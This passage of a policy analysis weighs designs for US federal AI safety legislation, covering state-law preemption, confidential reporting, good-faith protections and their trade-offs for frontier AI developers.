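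Trahan had not published new bill text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lau and colleagues' roundup of 1 December mentions none. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. He wants uniform national rules, and said in July that his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules but would reject one that acts as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a floor.

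OpenAI wants Congress to copy the common elements of the state laws, add to them, and preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation strongly opposes any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The group's plan would leave state laws in place. A developer that complied with a federal duty would also count as complying with any state duty that covers the same conduct and is no more protective than the federal one.

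That plan looks like the best of the four for keeping evidence, because it removes much of the duplicate work while still letting states ask for more. Critics can fairly object that one strict state could still burden the whole country. This objection is strongest if the state requires an audit before release, since a developer would probably delay a model everywhere instead of keeping it out of one state. It is much weaker if the state only asks for an extra report. Congress could bar states from holding up releases and still let them ask for information.

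### What each design saves

The entries below are judgements about the direction of each effect. Federal preemption would not change what a developer owes the EU.

| Design | Staff time | Delay to release | Trade secrets | Lawsuits or enforcement | Duplicate duties | Risk of helping foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties only for large developers | Much lower for exempt firms | Lower for exempt firms | Lower for exempt firms | Lower for exempt firms | Lower for exempt firms | Little change, since the leaders still report |
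| Confidential report, public summary | Slightly higher | No change | Much lower, unless it leaks | Somewhat lower | No change | Lower from publication, higher from spying |
| Short first report | Lower at the start | No change | Slightly lower at first | Lower | No change | Little change |
| Good-faith protection | Less time with lawyers | No change | No change | Much lower | No change | No change |
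| One report for several laws | Lower | Lower, if it covers tests | Depends on who gets copies | Little change | Much lower | Depends on who gets copies |
| Expiry date | Lower if a duty lapses | Lower if a duty lapses | Lower if a duty lapses | Lower if a duty lapses | Lower if a duty lapses | Little change |
| Federal ceiling | Lower | Lower, if states would have required tests | Lower | Lower | Nearly gone within the US | Slightly lower |
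| Federal floor | Slightly lower | Little change | Little change | Little change | Somewhat lower | Little change |

No combination of these designs removes the conflict between secrecy and public trust. A confidential report keeps useful details from Chinese developers, but it also keeps them from the voters and researchers who might doubt the government's conclusion. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey which found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Many of them may not take an official's word that a secret report was reassuring. An outside assessor with full access could vouch for the summary, though the public would then have to trust the assessor.

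Candour similarly conflicts with accountability, because someone harmed by an incident may need the developer's report to prove a case. Aviation protects reports of honest mistakes but not of accidents, which works partly because pilots make many small mistakes for every crash. If a frontier model's first serious failure is also a disaster, developers may have few harmless mistakes to learn from beforehand.
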